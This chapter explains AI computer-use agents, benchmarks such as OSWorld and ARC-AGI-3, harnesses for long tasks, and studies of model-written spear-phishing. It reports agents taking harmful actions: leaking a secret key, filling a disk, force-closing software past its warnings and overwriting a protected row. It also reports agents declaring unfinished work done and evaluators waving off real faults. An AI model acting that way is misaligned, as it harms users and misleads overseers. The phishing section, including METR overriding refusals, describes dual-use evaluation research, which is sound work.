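Saved scripts and skills are most useful with software that accepts commands from other programs through a programming interface (API). For company portals and online forms that accept only clicks and typing, an agent needs computer use, which means operating the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Computer use usually takes more steps than calling an API, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

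### From a screenshot to a click

Computer use follows the ordinary tool loop, with a picture as the result of each call. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the task. To press a button, the model might write:

```
{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [912, 388]}
```

The two numbers give the button's horizontal and vertical position in pixels. The harness moves the pointer there, clicks, and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check what the click did. But a screenshot shows only part of the software's state, so it may look fine even if a file failed to save or a setting on another tab is wrong.

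Some harnesses add an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen that screen readers for blind users also use. The model can then pick an element from the list instead of estimating its position. Early agents needed marks drawn over the screenshot or a separate model to locate the target, whereas current models write the coordinates as ordinary text (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*). On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

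### One booking, changed two ways

Suppose a hotel guest wants to move a stay from 12–14 May to 19–21 May, and the agent starts on the hotel's website, already logged in. Using the screen, it might do the following:

1. Click "My bookings".
2. Click the booking.
3. Click "Change dates".
4. Click 19 May.
5. Click 21 May.
6. Click "Check availability".
7. Scroll down to the new price.
8. Click "Confirm".

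With one screenshot at the start and one after each action, the agent processes nine. If the hotel has an API, three calls are enough:

```
find_booking(guest="R. Osei")
check_dates(booking="H-4471", arrive="05-19", leave="05-21")
change_booking(booking="H-4471", arrive="05-19", leave="05-21")
```

Suppose a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and an API result takes 100. Because the harness resends the history with every request, the screenshots add up to 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 67,500 tokens over the task, and the API results to 100 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 600. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes the task 92% of the time using the screen and 97% using the API.

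Harnesses can reduce the number of screenshots a model has to process. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness deletes the ten oldest screenshots whenever 20 have built up. It also lets the model send up to 16 inputs at once, with a single screenshot at the end. The agent could click both dates this way, but it shouldn't include "Confirm" in the same batch, because it would then accept the new price before seeing it.

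The API method works only if the hotel offers those three commands and gives the agent access to them, while the screen method works on any booking site with the same few actions. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey, adds that people can follow an agent's clicks more easily than API calls made in the background.

### OSWorld, from 2024 to 2026

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, released in April 2024, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a saved copy of a computer with particular files and windows open. When the agent stops, a script checks the computer to see whether the agent succeeded.

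The best model in the original tests completed about 12% of the tasks. People completed 72.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page of collected test results. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised version of the tests, which fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the revised version in a single run, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. The 2024 and 2026 scores can't be compared exactly because of the revision, but it can't account for most of the rise.

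These tasks are short, however, with a median time of about two minutes for a person. XLANG Lab and its collaborators therefore built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks with a median time of about 1.6 hours. They host their own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that every run starts from the same state.

In one task, the agent files an expenses claim through an old-fashioned company portal. It has to follow a written guide, match receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model.

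At the end of each task, software checks the result against an average of 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the full-completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full-completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0% of tasks, but it cost about $25 per attempt, or roughly $200 per completed task.

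Opus 4.8 achieved its best score while sending actions in batches rather than one at a time. Batching reduced the average number of rounds per task from 190 to 103 but lowered the cost by only about 5%.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which includes credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks. The score therefore doesn't mean that Astra completed three and a half times as many tasks as Opus 4.8. An agent that passes 15 of 20 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 75% but a full-completion score of zero.

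Even the comparison between Astra's score and Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is only approximate, because OpenAI used the benchmark's August release instead of the June one, and only the tasks that work without internet access. On that same set, OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%, which puts Astra 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5. The improvement in speed is clearer, with Astra taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations and Sol roughly 75.

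OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a full-completion score for Astra. Steel.dev, a company that collects published results, lists a Simular AI agent with a partial score of 73.0%, close to Astra's, and a full-completion score of 28.25%. An agent can therefore get a partial score of 73% while leaving most tasks unfinished.

Agents have nevertheless come to fully complete more of the tasks since June. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* ranks Opus 5 first, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.67%. It also lists a second run with the same model and settings, at 31.43% and 68.31%. Neither full-completion figure equals a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the two runs may have covered different subsets. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. The best agents therefore probably complete between a third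 and nearly half of the tasks.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Many comparisons of screen control with programming interfaces also change the model, which makes the results hard to interpret. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models both ways on 440 tasks in 18 applications. In one condition, the agent could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. In the other, the agent typed commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source collection of command-line tools for desktop software, and could not write its own code to edit the files directly.

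GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks using the screen and 24.3% using commands. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did about twice as well with the screen. But the command collection was incomplete. By the researchers' count, it could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decided whether an agent had succeeded. They had GPT-5.5 repair the commands and then tested it on the same tasks again:

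| Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |

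The repairs used information from the grading scripts, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. Even so, missing commands explain much of screen control's initial advantage. For example, the agents could add chapter labels to an audiobook using Audacity's menus, but the original commands didn't reliably create the labels.

Models can perform about equally well with a screen interface and a text API when both offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck built one of each with identical functions for four tasks, including navigating a 3D building and marking objects in video. Gemini Flash models scored within four points either way, doing better with the screen on two tasks and with the API on the other two. In ordinary software, however, the commands available to an agent often cover only part of what a person can do on the screen.

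Screen control is most useful where no commands are available. Code is better for work with many items or a regular structure. In one task from Zhou and colleagues' study, agents had to draw a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connecting lines. All the agents using commands succeeded, while all those using the screen failed. In the runs the researchers inspected, the screen agents ran out of steps with the diagram partly drawn. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports similar results for phones, on 45 tasks chosen to suit commands, such as filtering records by several conditions. Agents using commands did better in every category and took an average of 10.7 steps, compared with 18.6 for agents using the screen.

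An agent that can both control a screen and use APIs or a command line can choose between them at each step. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, *Beyond Browsing* (2024) reports success rates of 14.8% with browsing, 29.2% with APIs and 38.9% with both. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line to screen control let one model complete 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks, a gain of about 17 percentage points. The researchers had trained that model to combine the two, so other models may gain less.

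The agents in OSWorld 2.0 also combined screen control with code, APIs and direct work on files, so its scores don't measure screen control alone. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to these other methods, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between them and the screen. Editing files directly sometimes caused new mistakes. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

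### Missed controls, moving targets and permanent mistakes

Agents that use the screen often can't find or correctly use the right menu, tab or setting. Zhou and colleagues classified 80 of GPT-5.4's failed runs and found that this was the main problem in 39%. In the rest, the model performed steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too soon. When the researchers gave it step-by-step instructions, including menu paths, for 176 tasks, it finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing the procedure is evidently not enough if the agent still clicks on the wrong thing or loses track of what it has already done.

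The screen can also change while the model is deciding what to do. One OSWorld 2.0 task takes place on a hotel booking site where a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent locates the close button in the screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. A person can close the pop-up easily. This helps explain why tasks that are quick for people can still be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

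Some mistakes are permanent. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't help if someone has already copied the key. Another agent had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A third got an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, an office program, and repeatedly forced the program to close, ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

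OpenAI tested models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke harmful side effects. By its own measure, GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and Astra in 2.4%. Adding an automatic reviewer lowered Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would cause harm in everyday use.

It is easier to limit what an agent can do through an API than through a screen. A hotel that doesn't want agents to cancel bookings can leave the cancel command out of its API. An agent using a guest's account through the screen can click any button the guest can, including "Cancel booking". To prevent unwanted cancellations, the harness has to recognise that click before carrying it out, and either block it or ask the guest first.

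## Tasks longer than one context window

Changing the hotel booking took eight actions, but building a web application can take thousands. Long jobs fail for two reasons that matter much less in short ones. Small chances of error at each step add up to a large chance of failure. The agent also loses track of its work, because the record no longer fits in the context window or because the window holds so much that the model overlooks what it needs. Chen and colleagues use the term "horizon gap" for the difference between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably finish over many. Typical signs are losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done and drifting from the original goal.

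### How errors accumulate

If a task has 100 steps, all of them have to be right, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Checking the work improves this a great deal. If tests catch half of the errors and the agent retries those steps once, each step ends up right with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99495,

and the chance for the whole task rises to about 60%. If the tests catch every error, the figure for each step is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and the chance for the whole task is 99%. The model is the same in all three cases. Catching half of its errors does about as much good as replacing it with a model that makes half as many.

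The calculation assumes that steps are independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't make one at step 11 more likely, and a retry has the same 99% chance of success as the first attempt. Real errors often break both assumptions because they come from a false belief that the agent keeps. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7 clearing the first level of a puzzle game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The model carried this belief into the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and never recovered. An agent that retries a step with the same false belief will probably repeat the mistake.

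Errors that cluster can also make an agent more successful than the formula predicts. If nine runs in ten contain no errors and a misunderstanding in the tenth causes 10% of its steps to fail, the average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the agent completes about 90% of its tasks instead of the predicted 37%. Retrying single steps would do little to fix the failed runs, because the agent has to discover the misunderstanding first. The success rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on a long task, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can do better.

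### Crowded windows

Even when the whole record fits in the window, models use it unevenly. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long exploratory tasks, cites earlier work on context rot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a more serious problem, in which models lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near its limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

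Newer models don't always handle long contexts better. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra was worse at long-context reasoning than the model it replaced. The remarks from OpenAI and Anthropic are observations from building harnesses, not controlled measurements, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

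### From one session to the next

Compaction lets an agent continue past the limit of its window, but it doesn't reliably keep a large project on course. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when given a harness with compaction and a one-line request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of room halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see some working features and conclude that the job was done.

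Anthropic's solution was to give the opening session a different task from all the others. An "initializer" agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress file and a list of features, and saves everything in Git, a program that records each version of a project. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries. One of them might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "A user can rename a saved conversation",
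  "steps": [
    "Open the menu beside a conversation",
    "Choose 'Rename' and type a new title",
    "Reload the page and check that the new title is still there"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every feature starts out marked as failing, so a later session that finds a half-built website also finds a long list of missing parts. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's staff, set out what each later session does:

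1. Read the progress file.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test, to make sure the application still works.
3. Choose exactly one feature that is marked as failing.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the new version in Git and mark the feature as passing.
6. End the session, so that the next one starts with an empty context window.

Each session needs only enough room for one feature. If a session goes wrong, the last working version is still in Git. The browser test catches some errors before other features depend on them, which should bring the largest gains, according to the arithmetic above. The list is in JSON because Anthropic found that its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a formatted text file, though the format doesn't prevent this. The agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, which is a weakness.

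A handoff still depends on someone choosing what to write down. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that such choices are hard to reverse and that nobody can be sure which details later steps will need. The hosted service it describes keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the agent can read any part of it. If the harness crashes, a new copy can load the log and resume from the last event.

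### Three long builds

Two projects from early 2026 show what such harnesses could produce. In work Anthropic described in March, agents built applications from requests about a sentence long. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February, reported on 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run.

| Project | Model | Time | Cost | What worked | Remaining faults |
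|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | The editing screens | Games ignored all input |
| Game maker, three agents | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Editors and a playable game | Characters overlapped platforms, and a wall blocked one level |
| Music program, three agents | Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 | Composing a short piece by typed request | Far from professional quality, and the music was poor |
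| C compiler, 16 agents | Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Building Linux for three types of processor | Slow output, and some parts borrowed from another compiler |

The time and cost of the single-agent run come from Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, a blog post about Anthropic's work.

For the game maker, a planner agent expanded the request into a description of 16 features. It left out most technical detail, because a mistake there would have spread through everything built later. A generator agent then built the features in ten stages, called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. After the generator's work, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent back a list of faults.

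Anthropic used separate agents to generate and evaluate work because agents tend to praise their own. In early runs the evaluator was still too lenient: it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. After that it caught faults that are easy to miss in the code, including an error in the delete key's logic.

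The three-agent version of the game maker was clearly better, but it cost about 22 times as much, and each version was run only once. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing up the work and how much from the larger budget. Giving the single agent $200 as well would have been a fairer test.

In its first report on the music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. One would expect these faults from an agent that stops once the screen looks like a music program. The evaluator could operate the program but couldn't hear it, so it could miss faults in the sound.

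### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's harness was simpler than Anthropic's application builder, with no planner and no agent in charge. Each of the 16 agents ran in a loop that started a new session, with an empty context window, whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected one of the claims and that agent had to choose another task. The agents also kept progress files for later sessions. They processed two billion input tokens over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about a million tokens and $10 per session.

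Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. Agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, so a faulty test leads them to solve the wrong problem. He kept the printed output short and put the details in a separate file to avoid filling the context window. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude has no sense of time and would otherwise spend hours on them.

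At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was a single enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having his test harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in that selection, and different agents could search different files.

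The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites and can build several large programs besides Linux, including the game Doom. But it cannot produce the compact 16-bit code that a PC needs when Linux starts, so it calls GCC for that step. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Its own assembler and linker, which handle the final stages of building a program, still had bugs. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

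Anthropic employs Carlini, but the code is public, and Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed it and was generally impressed. The agents had no internet access. Still, a C compiler is an unusually favourable project for this method, because few long projects have all three of its advantages: excellent existing tests, an established compiler (GCC) that could supply correct answers, and training data that very probably included the source code of other compilers.

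### What later models made unnecessary

Several parts of these harnesses became obsolete within months. Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early, and compaction alone did not fix this, so it needed regular context resets, in which a new session starts with an empty window. Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, and Anthropic's engineers came to regard the resets as "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson said in their talk that the change came one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the exact timing is uncertain.

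The sprints were removed next. Opus 4.5 had needed its work divided into single features, but Opus 4.6 worked on the music program for more than two hours without this division. The evaluator now checked the application after the build instead of after each sprint.

Anthropic kept the planner, because without it the generator attempted a much smaller application. The evaluator became optional. It only added expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably by itself, but it still caught real faults on harder ones. The engineer first removed many parts at once, but quality fell and it was unclear which part had mattered. Removing them one at a time made this clearer.

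The compiler project shows the models' progress more directly, because Carlini used it to test the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

None of these projects isolates the effect of memory, because the model, tools, tests and budget all varied. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and gives no instructions. The player can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset, though many games allow only some of these actions. In one game, the player disarms turrets while crossing a maze. In another, rewinding creates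 a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to send ghosts to hold switches open.

Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and what they learn on early levels is essential on later ones. An agent that forgets its discoveries must make them again, and every extra action lowers its score. If a typical person takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the level's score is

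S = min((h / a)², 1.15).

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a six-level game is worth six times as much as the first. People have solved every game, but not always efficiently, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%.

ARC Prize made the human baseline easier to match after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now uses the median of those who finished the level. Scores from different months are therefore not exactly comparable, but the change cannot explain the rise in scores since the launch. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% soon afterwards.

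### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, which uses unpublished games. OpenAI's engineers then looked at how the model had played and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning, the text it writes before choosing a move, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to reinterpret the game each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

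OpenAI changed both of these by keeping the reasoning from turn to turn and replacing deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to start from scratch.

In this test, a company evaluated its own model and changed two settings at once. The 38.3% also comes from the public games, so it can't be compared directly with the official 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, and that comparison has the same problem.

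François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the main point. He thought that a harness made for the benchmark, or one that contains knowledge of its format, should not be allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when each company uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

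### Notes or retained reasoning

ARC Prize then ran the comparison itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it on the unpublished games with two harnesses. In the "Standard" harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, shown here with costs to the nearest $100:

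| Reasoning effort | Score with self-chosen notes | Score with retained reasoning and compaction | Cost with notes | Cost with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
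| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best score was 62.7% with notes and 99.9% with the adapter, and the 99.9% result cost about $7,300 less. In games solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra invented a compact shorthand to record positions, rules and planned moves, and ARC Prize singled out its notes for their precision. But even a good summary of the current state may omit the evidence for a rule, and without that evidence the model can't easily tell whether the rule was wrong. This is a guess about why notes did worse, because the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

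Both conditions used the same weights and games, and neither harness let the model run code, so the comparison isolates how a model keeps its earlier work. On these games the effect was very large, but the comparison doesn't show how much each setting contributed. The bottom row of the table is a hint that compaction matters a lot, because a model with its reasoning switched off should have little reasoning to retain, yet it still gained more than 60 points.

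OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction. Some of the gain may come from testing Astra under the conditions it was trained for, and a model with different training might gain less. The games also limit how far the result applies, because their rules never change and each level has a definite end, as ARC Prize itself points out, while an office project has shifting goals and contradictory documents. Memory doesn't replace ability either, since Sol had the same two settings and reached only 38.3%, even though it played the public games.

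With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW warns against a comparison that spread widely after Astra's release, which set Sol's 7.8% against a 99.9% that Astra scored with a different harness.

### A complete log and an unverified 99.95%

Fox and colleagues at Duke University tested another form of memory. Their harness, PRO-LONG, writes every action and the resulting game board to a text file, and the agent searches that file with ordinary search commands or its own Python scripts. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the rules, replayed every logged action through it, and corrected a rule when the predicted boards differed from the real ones.

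The comparison agent had the same coding tools and could write its own notes, but it had no automatic log. Across three models on the 25 public games, the log added 18.0 percentage points on average. Extra tools for taking notes added little. With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 reached 41.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 42.4%. With a higher limit, Fable 5 reached 97.4%, counting the better of two runs on each game.

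The makers of Strands, an open-source kit for building agents, adapted this method for Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the agent completed every level, and compares its score with the 30.16% that ARC Prize had verified for the model in July. But the two tests almost certainly used different games. Strands refers to 25 games, the size of the public set, whereas the unpublished set has 55, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The announcement also mentions no outside verification. The gap of almost 70 points therefore reflects both the harness and any difference between the sets of games.

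The claim is still plausible. Fable 5 had come close to that score with PRO-LONG, and TNW reports that an Nvidia harness also got Opus 5 through every level. The Decoder reported that models had solved only six of the 25 public games in ARC Prize's own tests by the time Opus 5 came out, so the harness probably made a large difference. Strands has published its code, so others can check the claim.

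### Whose ability a harness measures

ARC Prize keeps specialised harnesses out of its official ranking because people who know a test can build their own solutions into the software. The score then reflects the builders' intelligence as well as the model's. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used the same hand-made harness on two games and scored 97.1% on a familiar one and zero on an unfamiliar one.

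This objection applies to some harnesses more than others. WorldModeler, which Fox and colleagues compared with their own harness, gives the agent about 600 lines of instructions on building a simulator of each game, and helper agents to process the images. PRO-LONG's prompt has about 30 lines, and its log contains no theory of how the games work. PRO-LONG also improved results on NetHack, a much older dungeon game, to as much as 2.2 times those of the same agent without a log. Retained reasoning and compaction are even more general, since OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

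The official harness also reflects choices about memory. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It now publishes labeled results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The most informative next test for the Strands agent would be the 55 unpublished games, which its builders could not have studied.

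## Spear-phishing campaigns and other long attack operations

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, in order to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Spear-phishing tailors the message to one person, using facts such as their job, interests or colleagues. A spear-phishing campaign, like the long builds and games, can run far beyond one context window. Several studies have measured how well models find these facts and write the messages, but the main ones cover only the first message.

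### From one message to a campaign

To write one short spear-phishing email, a model needs perhaps a page of facts about one person. A campaign has many targets, and the attacker has to keep the facts about each one separate. Some targets also reply, and the attacker's answers have to agree with earlier messages. With enough targets, the facts and correspondence outgrow even the largest context window, as the 600 bridge reports did.

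A spear-phishing campaign needs saved files only once targets reply. If each target gets one email with no follow-up, the harness can treat each target as a separate short job, and the context window never has to hold more than one person's details.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a different email to each of more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails in under two hours for $10.

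Hazell's main argument is that ordinary people can become worth targeting if tailoring a message costs almost nothing. Attackers who research every victim by hand concentrate on a few rich or powerful people, because only those victims are worth the effort. The argument depends on the cheap messages working, which the experiment couldn't show because Hazell judged their realism himself and never sent them.

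METR tested the whole phishing task rather than only the writing. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks, one of which was to obtain the university login of a real student who had consented. METR's staff intercepted the agents' emails and planned to play the student in any exchange that followed. They also overrode the models' refusals because they were testing the agents' ability rather than their willingness.

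Three of the agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. None completed the task, even in part. One described the steps without carrying them out, and another got stuck looking for the university's logo. A third guessed an email address and never built the website that the deception required. The fourth took more than 100 actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck in a loop while trying to put the page online.

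The first of these mistakes happened when the agent passed the research to a second agent with an empty context window. The first agent's instructions named the university, but it didn't pass that on. The second agent found someone else with the same name, so the draft email used facts about the wrong person. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often left out essential information when they passed work to one another. The run also ended before the agent had sent the simulated student an email.

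### Three studies with human participants

Later studies tested model-written messages on people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to volunteers recruited around universities. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, asked people how they would respond to emails tailored to them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to the staff of a German university as part of its security training.

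| | Heiding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101 volunteers | 60 researchers and other professionals | 7,741 university staff |
| What they knew | They had agreed to receive marketing emails, and learned about the phishing afterwards | They had given informed consent to assess emails written for their own address | They knew a phishing exercise was coming and could not opt out |
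| Messages per person | One, sent | Seven, shown in a survey | One, sent |
| What the study measured | Clicks on a link | Whether people said they would click | Clicks on a link |
| Comparison | An ordinary phishing email, and one written by experts | The same models without web search | Generic emails, and emails a person had tailored |
| Main result | 12% for the ordinary email, 54% for experts, 54% for full automation, 56% for automation with human help | GPT-4o rose from 10% to 20% with search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21.7% to 26.7% | 10.0% for model-tailored emails, about 4% for generic ones, 24.2% for human-tailored ones |

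The click rates of 54% and 10% are not comparable. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers expected emails from the researchers' project, whereas the university in the other study had warned its staff about phishing a week before the first messages and sent them training material. Czybik and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. The studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues ran small open models on their own hardware, while Heiding and colleagues used the leading commercial models of 2024.

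The studies handled consent differently because it is hard to test a deception on people who know about it. A university review board allowed Heiding and colleagues to conceal the purpose of their emails and explain it afterwards. Kim and colleagues told participants what the study involved, but people may not treat a real inbox the way they say they would in a survey. Czybik and colleagues did not ask for individual consent. The university's administration and its elected staff council had approved the training as mandatory, data protection officers reviewed the study, and the researchers read every email before it went out. They analysed clicks only in aggregate and penalised nobody.

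Heiding and colleagues conclude that full automation performed "on par with human experts", but each group had only about 25 people. The click rates of 54%, 54% and 56% correspond to 13 or 14 people in each group. With groups this small, the true rates for experts and automation could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The gap between these three groups and the group that received an ordinary phishing email is much too large to be chance.

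Everyone in the expert-email group received the same invitation to join a research project, which suited students from many fields, while the model wrote a separate email for each person. Automated tailoring therefore matched one good general email on a university audience, but the study didn't compare the model with an expert who had researched each recipient.

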